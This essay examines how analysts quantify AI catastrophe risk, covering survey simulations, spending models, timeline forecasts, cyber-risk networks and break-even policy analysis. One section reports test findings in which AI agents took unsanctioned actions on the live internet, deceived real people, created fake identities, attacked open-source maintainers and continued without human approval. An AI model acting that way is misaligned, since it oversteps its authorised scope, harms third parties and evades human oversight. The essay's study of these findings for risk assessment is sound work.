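Carlsmith knew that the number of steps can influence the answer. He rewrote the argument with three steps and again got about 5 percent, but he had deliberately made the two sets of probabilities consistent. He doubts that the exercise does much to remove this bias.

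### Survey answers used as distributions

In 2022 a health economist replaced Carlsmith's single numbers with survey answers. The 42 respondents came from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. For each question, the computer picked one person's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times.

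Each input distribution was in effect an empirical distribution function of the respondents' opinions, so its width shows how much they disagreed. If they all shared a mistaken belief, the distribution would be narrow and wrong.

The economist calculated a risk of 18.7 percent using single values from the survey. The questions assumed that advanced AI would eventually exist, with no deadline, so this figure isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 5 percent. The simulation's headline result was much lower, at 1.6 percent. About half the runs gave a risk below 3 percent, and about one in twenty gave 50 percent or more.

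Most of that reduction comes from the choice of average. The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary mean does. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 25.5 percent, which is the figure an analyst needs to calculate an expected loss, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only 9 percent.

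Picking each answer separately also ignores which answers came from the same person, as pooling two experts' distributions input by input does. Suppose one respondent gives 90 percent for all six steps and another gives 30 percent for all six. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53 percent and 0.07 percent, which average 27 percent. If the computer instead picks each step's answer at random from the two, the average risk is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. People who are pessimistic about one step are probably often pessimistic about others, so the mixing probably lowered the survey's average too.

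### Uniform distributions for risk and for spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of GDP a society should spend each year on preventing human extinction by AI. He gives all five of his uncertain inputs a uniform distribution.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 0 to 2% | Jones considers the range relatively conservative |
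| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 0 to 100% | Every possible value |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0 to 99% | Almost every possible value |
| Value of a person's remaining life | $5 million to $15 million | The $10 million that US agencies commonly use, plus or minus half |
| Years until the risk is realised | 5 to 20 | Recent advances in AI |

Only the value of life has an established basis in public policy, and Jones cites figures from the EPA and other agencies. The lower limit allows for existing estimates that may be too high, and the upper limit allows for longer lives if AI improves medicine.

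Across 10 million random draws, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of draws and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent.

Jones cites a survey in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Both are higher than his maximum risk of 2 percent, so he repeats the calculation with a maximum of 10 percent. Average spending rises to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of draws with no spending falls to 12.8 percent.

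Jones does not test other distribution shapes, and the shape could matter as much as the maximum. With his baseline values for the other inputs, spending is worthwhile only if the extinction risk is above about 0.24 percent. His uniform distribution gives a 12 percent chance that the risk is below that threshold, while a log-uniform distribution from 0.01 to 2 percent would give a 60 percent chance. Someone who is unsure whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand might find the log-uniform distribution more natural.

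Using distributions instead of single values also has a large effect. With single baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP, almost twice the Monte Carlo average. One reason is uncertainty about how effective the spending would be. The baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best level falls to 7.2 percent of GDP if it would remove only 20 percent, because the money achieves less, and to 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent, because society can buy most of the available safety for less. Spreading probability over both possibilities therefore lowers the average.

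Jones handles the value of future generations differently from the other inputs, running separate calculations for two moral views instead of assigning them probabilities. The main calculation gives future generations no value. The other counts a future population as large as the present one, which raises average spending to 18.4 percent of GDP. Keeping the views separate is sensible because no measurement could show which one is right.

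The 65.1 percent figure reflects the ranges and distribution shapes that Jones chose, so it is a probability only for someone who shares those beliefs. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

### Lognormal distributions for dates

Carlsmith's first step has a deadline, so its probability depends on how soon AI systems become capable enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when an AI company will have such a system. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

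Their simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls to a given level, here 80 percent. This length is the system's time horizon. Eli Lifland used these inputs:

| Input | Median | 80% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | 15 minutes | None | METR's result for one model |
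| Time horizon of a superhuman coder | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Judgement, allowing for differences between METR's tasks and real work |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months in different data |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Past falls in price, adjusted by judgement |

Lifland and Jurkovic turn each interval into a lognormal distribution, as an analyst would with an expert's quantiles. For the two ends of an 80 percent interval, the formulas are

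median = √(lower × upper)

σ = ln(upper / lower) / 2.563

For the doubling time, this gives a median of 4.7 months, close to the 4.5 they state, and a σ of 0.50.

The upper limit in the second row is 14,400 times the lower one, but the resulting range of dates is much narrower, because the date depends on the number of doublings, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the final horizon and the starting one. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to one month takes 9.4 doublings, and going to 1,200 years takes 23.2. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is 3.5 years and 8.7 years.

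The parameter in the last row affects the date directly, so its long tail matters more. A lognormal distribution with an 80 percent interval of 0.5 to 30 months has a median of about 4 months but a mean of about 14.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in their second method, which starts from the date when AI systems will do about as well as the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to overcome several remaining obstacles. Lifland gives lognormal distributions to six obstacles besides the time horizon, including large codebases and work without clear feedback. Their medians add up to about 24 months of progress at the 2024 rate, but their means add up to about 68.

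Lifland and Jurkovic assume that the obstacles are positively correlated, because an AI system that has difficulty with one will probably have difficulty with others. The correlation widens the distribution of the total.

The evidence for the obstacles varies widely. The estimate for cost and speed draws on data about falling prices, while a final allowance of 5.5 months covers "unknown unknowns". Forecasters also differed widely in their estimates. For working without external feedback, the median was 3 months for Nikola Jurkovic, 6 for Lifland, and 18.3 for two professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch.

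Forecasters also use judgement to adjust a simulation's output. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that the FutureSearch forecasters set their final estimate about a year later than the model's because governments might intervene and companies might have setbacks or not give superhuman coders full priority. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the forecast saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

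### Inputs without a distribution

A simulation can treat its most obvious uncertainties carefully and still fix an important number without comment. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, identifies two examples in the time-horizon method. The starting horizon was always exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own graph shows error bars. More importantly, one version of the growth curve made each doubling faster than the one before by a fixed 10 percent.

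If the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

The total can't exceed T/α, however large n becomes. For T = 4.5 and α = 0.1 this limit is 45 months, so under this curve a system would reach any time horizon within that time. The table gives the months needed to reach three horizons, before adjusting for cost or for AI speeding up research.

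| Reduction per doubling | 1 month | 10 years | 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 73 | 104 |
| 5% | 34 | 51 | 63 |
| 10% | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| 15% | 23 | 28 | 29 |

If the reduction is 10 percent, moving the required horizon across Lifland's whole 80 percent interval changes the date by only 13 months. If the required horizon is 10 years, changing the reduction from 5 to 15 percent changes the date by 23 months. The reduction, which originally had no distribution, therefore affects the date more than the required horizon, which had the widest one. Lifland gave the reduction a distribution in a May 2025 update. Together with other changes, this moved the median date from 2027 to 2029 with the first method and from 2028 to 2030 with the second.

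The choice of curve is itself an input. Lifland gave probabilities of 45 percent each to ordinary exponential growth and the accelerating curve, and 10 percent to a slowing one. This mixes competing shapes in one simulation, which EPA generally advises against. Separate runs would have shown that the first two curves differ by about three years, at 73 and 37 months.

METR had only 11 data points, and titotal shows that they are compatible with very different forecasts. Two curves with three parameters each fit the data almost equally well, but one predicts an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. Across six curves, each supported by an argument about which data to trust, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranges from less than a year away to never.

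The critique also shows how a fitted curve can lend authority to a judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, after assuming a ceiling for the score, and it put the date when AI systems would match the best humans roughly between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He told titotal that the fitted curve had informed these choices. His wider interval may well be the better one, since the fitted curve reflects uncertainty only about the ceiling, but it is an expert's opinion and a reader should know that. (The forecast did list the interval in a table, as titotal acknowledged in a correction.)

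In a reply below the critique, Lifland accepted several of the criticisms but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He called the forecast the best available, "unfortunately", and challenged others to improve on it. The best available forecast can still have inaccurate distributions. Publishing every input is an advantage, though, because titotal could not have found the fixed 10 percent in a forecast that gave only a date.

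The group has since rebuilt its model. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each forecaster weights three methods of estimating when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, and the model combines the results. Judgement about which method to trust is still an input. The forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so a catastrophe model that used them would need another input for delays caused by regulation or by companies choosing to slow down.

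### Attack rates, losses and the effect of AI

Criminals and spies attack computer systems constantly, so an analyst can base part of a cyber-risk model on records of past attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the non-profit SaferAI uses baseline data to estimate the risk without AI, then estimates how much AI increases it.

The second estimate comes from a Delphi process, in which experts give their answers, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. SaferAI also gets estimates from large language models and compares them with the experts'. It combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, which specifies how each quantity depends on others, and samples from the network to get a distribution of results.

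A simple formula shows what each source has to supply:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × probability of success × average loss per success

Suppose AI increases the number of attempts by half and raises the probability of success from 2 to 3 percent. The expected loss is then 2.25 times as large, whatever the original number of attempts or the average loss. SaferAI reports both the proportionate increase in expected harm and the uncertainty in total risk. Estimating the proportionate increase takes less information, but a government deciding how much to spend on defence needs the total.

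Even with good records, most of the uncertainty may come from the effect of AI. Suppose an industry suffered 20 serious attacks in the past ten years. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate, a 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is 1.2 to 3.1 a year, so the upper limit is about 2.5 times the lower. If experts think that AI could leave the rate unchanged or multiply it by up to ten, the upper limit of their range is ten times the lower.

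Language models cost little to run, so SaferAI can use them to estimate many more inputs than a panel of human experts could. Comparing the models' estimates with the experts' is a useful check, but agreement wouldn't show that either is right, because language models learn from what people have written and may repeat the experts' errors.

Some of SaferAI's estimates depend on key risk indicators, which are measurements that should change as AI becomes more dangerous. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) develops a similar idea, in which experts judge what a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) implies for the risk. An analyst can then test a new AI system and look up the corresponding estimate without convening the experts again. Although the score is measured, its link to harm is still a judgement, and that link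 stops being informative once most new systems get nearly every task right.

Other work adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for systems such as nuclear plants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to SaferAI's cyber paper, cites the established literature on the method and on expert judgement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors search systematically for hazards, trace chains of causes forwards and backwards, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. The search and tracing make them less likely to overlook a route to disaster, and the workbook shows why they chose each probability. But where there are no data, the probabilities still come from the assessors' judgement.

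### Expert panels and their record

Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The mean estimate of existential risk was above 10 percent. The median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so a modeller who prefers the median can double the input by choosing the question with the higher figure.

The choice of participants also affects the estimates. Carlsmith warns that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are heavily selected for being concerned about it, and that he can't easily correct for their influence on him. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute dealt with selection by recruiting 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Studying such a group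 can show why people disagree, but the group's average estimate would depend on whom the organisers invited.

Nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe by 2070 or 2100, but forecasts of AI progress now have a short record. When the AI Futures Project compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with events in 2026, it concluded that progress was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted. The story, published in April 2025, has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. If the slower pace continued, the coder would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. However, the group was grading its own work, and a steady pace so far is weak evidence about progress that is supposed to accelerate.

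A good record on near-term progress may also reveal little about how reliable someone's long-term forecasts are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025, so benchmark results could help to show which group is right. But as Epoch AI points out, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Two such forecasters could have the same record on benchmarks but provide very different dates for a catastrophe model.

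## Which inputs to an AI catastrophe model each method can supply

Benchmark scores are at best indirect evidence about a catastrophe. Since the summer of 2026, analysts have had some direct counts of how often AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do harmful things nobody asked them to do. With these counts, an analyst can estimate the rate of a repeated event much as the EPA estimates a contaminant concentration. Most other inputs still have no data.

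### Rates measured in tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. It had run a challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

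Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. If the runs are independent, the analyst can put a 95 percent interval around an observed share q with Wilson's formula, where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 4.5 to 14 percent. The rates differ greatly between models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine affected runs must have been runs of Mythos 5.

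| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5 to 14% |

The overall figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had run all seven models the same number of times and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 3.4 percent.

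The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. If this made the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to 3.6–18 percent.

### Whether a test run represents ordinary use

To measure the most that the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as having no legitimate solution. Some agents broke the rules even when they had the information they needed, so problems with the instructions don't explain every violation.

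EPA would treat the results of this test as surrogate data for a model of public use. Most of the test conditions probably raised the rate. But AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. An agent might act more freely against targets it thinks are fictional, or behave better because it suspects a test, so an analyst can't be sure that 8 percent is an upper limit for ordinary use.

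The experts at EPA's 1998 workshop suggested asking whether data are "good enough to replace an assumption". AISI's data are probably good enough for a model of agents that researchers run inside AI companies or testing bodies, with filters off and internet access. For public use, the data show only that the rate can be well above zero under some conditions.

Even a well-measured rate may not last, because developers keep replacing their models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after GPT-5.6 Sol, an analyst who had measured Sol's rate couldn't assume it applied to Astra.

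OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. In its system card, the document that accompanies a release, OpenAI also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. But the card also describes less reassuring independent evaluations, which the security company Socket discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In these simulations, Astra attempted attacks on people who maintain open-source software, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval. Socket objects that OpenAI left these findings out of the launch announcement.

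Both sets of results may be accurate, since a model can behave well at office work and badly on a hard cybersecurity task. If so, there is no single rate at which AI agents exceed their authority. The analyst has to specify the model, the task and the safeguards, and repeat the measurement after each release. The workshop experts noted that an assessment can represent a population well at one time and badly at another. The population of AI agents changes with every major release, much faster than people's body weights, which change over decades.

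A model of next year's risk needs a rate for agents that don't exist yet. When assessors are unsure which surrogate study to use, EPA advises calculating the risk with each and comparing the results. An analyst could do the same with AISI's rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a future agent's rate could fall outside the range of those two existing models.

### Dates and losses

Expert judgement is better suited to the dates of AI milestones than to most other inputs. AI developers publish results every few months, so an analyst can ask experts for date ranges for upcoming milestones and soon check how accurate they were. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who reject probabilities of existential catastrophe as a guide to policy, write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasting milestones is more achievable,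 and that skill at it is evidence of future skill.

Their reservation is about definitions. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 96 percent probability of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they thought too weak to matter much for policy. A catastrophe model that used this forecast for the arrival of dangerous AI would have a well-supported distribution for the date of a different event.

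A default shape such as the uniform distribution is poorly suited to the arrival date of a milestone, because it requires a latest possible date and the milestone may never arrive. A uniform distribution over the years 2027 to 2050 gives a 17 percent probability of arrival by the end of 2030. Extending the range to 2100 lowers that probability to 5 percent, although only the analyst's choice of final year has changed.

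Records of past losses can supply a distribution for ordinary incidents, but probably not for catastrophes. Suppose losses from cyberattacks fit a lognormal distribution with a median of $1 million. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 2, a loss above $1 trillion has a probability of about one in 400 billion. If it is 3, the probability is about one in 480,000. Extrapolating from small losses to catastrophes would therefore require a very precise estimate of the standard deviation, and the largest losses would have to arise in the same way as the small ones.

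Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impacts as a case where such extrapolation works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to the frequency and energy of impacts. No comparable theory connects a small AI incident to a global disaster.

Bounds are more useful for deaths than for financial damage, because a disaster can't kill more people than are alive, while financial damage has no such clear maximum. Whether to count future generations is a moral question, so separate calculations like Jones's suit it better than any distribution.

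### Six steps without data

A step that happens once or not at all has no rate to measure. Suppose an analyst divides a route to catastrophe into six steps, as Carlsmith did, and can defend only the claim that each conditional probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of the catastrophe is then between 0.1⁶ (one in a million) and 0.9⁶ (0.53). The analyst doesn't need to assume the steps are independent, because each probability takes the earlier steps as given.

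A default shape would turn this range into a single figure, but which figure depends on the shape and on how the analyst's uncertainties about the six steps are related:

| Assumption about the six probabilities | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform, independent | 0.23% |
| Uniform, independent | 1.6% |
| Log-uniform, all six equal | 4.0% |
| Uniform, all six equal | 8.5% |

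The highest mean is about 37 times the lowest, although all four rows use the same information. Independent uniform distributions between 0 and 1 would also give the 1.6 percent mean, because the midpoint is still one half. Any evidence that justified the narrower limits therefore had no effect on that mean.

If the analyst learns that one step has a probability of at most 0.1, the upper bound falls from 0.53 to 0.059, even if the analyst learns nothing about the other five. Showing that the risk is high takes evidence about every step. Even if five of the probabilities were exactly 0.9, a sixth that could be as low as 0.1 would keep the lower bound at 0.059. Ruling out one route is therefore easier than showing that it is likely, but any other routes remain open.

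Some of the workshop experts suggested scenario analysis for inputs that can't reasonably be given a distribution. The analyst could assume that the first few steps of a scenario have happened and estimate the damage that would follow. An electricity company, for example, could use that estimate to plan its emergency procedures, but to decide how much to spend on them compared with flood defences, it also needs some idea of how likely each event is.

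### Asking experts about the steps

The next question in EPA's flow charts is whether the steps are amenable to expert judgment. Carlsmith's first three steps concern what developers can build, what they have reason to build and how hard it is to build it safely. Evidence about these accumulates as companies release and test new systems, so experts can sometimes discover that they were wrong. His last three steps concern a disaster on a scale that nobody has seen AI cause, and whether people could recover from it, so no expert has seen how comparable cases turn out.

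An analyst could therefore use expert estimates for the first three steps and bounds for the last three. Carlsmith's values for the first three multiply to 0.208. If each of the last three probabilities is between 0.1 and 0.9, the probability of catastrophe is between 0.02 percent and 15 percent. That range is still wide, but this method separates the inputs based on informed judgement from those that are bounded because their values are unknown.

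Attempts to elicit the whole probability at once have produced large disagreements. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months in which AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters tried to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
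|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Generalist forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers found that few participants changed their minds, even though they had a financial incentive to persuade others. The participants had little evidence that could persuade either side, whereas further measurements may eventually settle a disagreement among Morgan's interviewees about a physical quantity.

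Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy, which might otherwise show whom to trust, can't reveal a tendency to overestimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except when it is below 1 percent, in which case this forecaster says 1 percent. The error affects only one question in a hundred and makes little difference even there. By their calculation, detecting it would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

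Those numbers depend on the mix of questions. If 300 independent events each had a 1 percent chance of happening, as a forecaster had said, the chance that none of them would happen is only 4.9 percent. A few thousand questions about rare events would therefore be enough to detect a large overestimate clearly. That solves the statistical problem, but it is still hard to say which rare events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe for success in forecasting them to count as evidence of skill in forecasting one.

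### The dispute over using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor have a further objection to using the probabilities in policy, besides the spread of answers. A forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, a reliable model of how the event comes about, or personal judgement. They argue that AI catastrophe has no useful records and no reliable model, which leaves only judgement. A company may act on a guess, but they think a government owes people a better justification before it restricts their freedom, especially if the restrictions mainly burden certain groups.

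They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, but only a very small penalty for overestimating a tiny risk. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive.

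Their later work keeps this position. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) says that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and that even the direction of a policy's effects can be uncertain. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might make a superintelligent system easier to contain, but could also concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same vulnerable systems. They prefer policies that help whatever the level of risk, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) sets out the downsides of restrictions. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its objection that such measures tend to restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms.

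The main reply is that a government can't avoid weighing the risk, because it has to divide limited money and attention between AI, pandemics, floods and everything else. If officials leave catastrophe out of a cost-benefit total because its probability is unknown, they get the same total as if the probability were zero. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but one that is harder for others to check or correct than a number.

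Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on the 2024 essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. In the same comment on the essay's page, he accepts that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but asks whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

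Narayanan and Kapoor have good grounds for doubting the published probabilities, but those grounds count equally against confidence that the risk is small. They treat overestimating and underestimating the risk differently because of a political principle that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify it. A reader who doesn't share that principle, or who thinks potential victims are owed as much consideration as developers, has less reason to accept this asymmetry.

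Officials who have to weigh the risk need to know whether it is large enough to justify a particular measure, and they may be able to determine that without agreeing on a probability. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how the analyst intends to use the model.

### Finding which inputs matter

A model can help set research priorities even if its probabilities are crude. The simplest measure of an input's importance is the sensitivity ratio, the percentage change in the result divided by the percentage change in the input. But EPA points out that in a formula that only multiplies its inputs, this ratio is 1 for every input. Raising any of the six probabilities by 10% raises the product by 10%.

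The analyst therefore has to consider how uncertain each input is. In the six-step model, an input can change the answer by a factor equal to its upper limit divided by its lower limit. A probability between 0.1 and 0.9 can change the answer by a factor of nine, and so can one between 0.01 and 0.09, although its range is only 8 percentage points wide. A probability between 0.8 and 0.9 can change the answer by only an eighth, so research on that step would accomplish little.

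The same check applies to AISI's data. A model might multiply the number of agent runs by the share with unsanctioned actions and by the probability that such a run causes serious harm. In AISI's test, the upper limit for the share is about three times the lower limit. None of the ten affected runs is known to have caused harm, which is compatible with a probability of harm anywhere from zero to about 26 percent at the 95 percent level, assuming the runs are independent. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Running the same test another thousand times would improve the estimate of the share, but studying how often people catch such attempts could be more informative.

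### Finding a policy's break-even probability

A researcher who builds models of AI risk made the case for starting from the decision in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter. He wrote that a probability of doom matters only in relation to specific decisions, so the first step is to determine their thresholds. For a policy that reduces the probability of a disaster, the threshold is the probability at which its expected benefits equal its costs:

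p* = (C − B) / (r × L)

Here C is the cost of the policy, B is the value of any other benefits, L is the loss from the disaster and r is the share of the risk that the policy removes. If the probability of the disaster without the policy is above p*, the policy is worth its cost on average.

Suppose a government is considering whether to require outside monitoring of AI agents used inside the companies that develop them. Monitoring would cost $20 billion over ten years, and its only benefit would be to remove a fifth of the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The break-even probability of a disaster is 20 / (0.2 × 10,000), or 1 percent over the ten years.

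Officials now only have to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 percent. But r and L are uncertain too, and they affect the threshold a great deal:

| Share of risk removed | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Break-even analysis shows what people have to believe to support or oppose the policy. It still requires judgement, because the thresholds range from 0.04 to 40 percent. An official who accepts the middle figures and goes by expected costs, but still rejects monitoring, is treating the risk as less than 1 percent.

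Other benefits lower the threshold. If monitoring also prevented $15 billion of ordinary cybercrime, the break-even probability would fall to 0.25 percent. With $20 billion it would be zero, and the policy would be worth having even if a catastrophe were impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of measure. They also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which would make r negative. The formula then gives no threshold, and a higher probability of disaster makes the restriction look worse, so people who agree on the probability can still want opposite policies if they disagree about whether restriction reduces the risk.

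The probability without the policy is hard to define in this formula. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that AI companies try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons, so it is unclear which precautions belong in that baseline. The cost is also hard to define if the policy restricts people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a price on such a restriction.

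Suppose the disaster would happen through the six steps, all within the ten years. With bounds of one in a million and 0.53, its probability could be above or below 1 percent. It must be above 1 percent if each step has a conditional probability of at least 0.47, and below 1 percent if any step has a probability under about 0.016. Experts may find it easier to say whether every step is roughly as likely as not than to give six exact probabilities.

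If the bounds don't settle the decision, the analyst can judge how plausible different values within them are, or use a rule such as minimising the worst expected cost. When the government could wait for more research, judging plausibility has the advantage of letting the analyst estimate what that research is worth. Suppose officials consider probabilities of 0.1 percent and 3 percent equally plausible. Monitoring would lose $18 billion on average in the first case and gain $40 billion in the second, so adopting it now has an expected gain of $11 billion. If research could reveal the true probability first, they would adopt monitoring only in the second case, for an expected gain of $20 billion. The research would be worth up to $9 billion, ignoring any harm from the delay. Bounds alone can't give that figure, because it depends on how plausible each case is.

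Advocates of action don't always rely on a headline probability either. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on preparing governments for very powerful AI, starts from a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years and argues that governments should build expertise and institutions now, because doing so takes years. A break-even calculation would make that argument easier to test by finding the probability below which the preparations wouldn't be worth their cost.

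### Reporting a headline probability

Estimating a single probability of catastrophe places the strictest requirements on the inputs. Every step needs a value, and readers will often see the result without the reasoning. The available data and bounds don't determine the values for the six steps, so a figure such as Carlsmith's 5 percent has to be someone's degree of belief.

Readers can still learn from such an estimate how seriously one person takes the risk after studying it, and they can examine the reasons for each step. But they may interpret the same number in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. They would have called her an optimist only if her figure had been about a thousand times lower.

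The choice of summary statistic can matter as much as the inputs. Alex Bates, whose survey-based simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was described earlier, warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent, but a government can't calculate an expected loss from that statement.

The experts at EPA's workshop concluded that analysts assessing pollution should aim for accuracy and leave any deliberate caution to decision makers, because exaggerating one risk can draw attention away from others. The high stakes of an AI catastrophe may also tempt some analysts to choose cautious inputs. If an analyst raises each of six probabilities by a fifth to be safe, their product almost triples, and a reader who sees only the product can't tell how much of it comes from caution.
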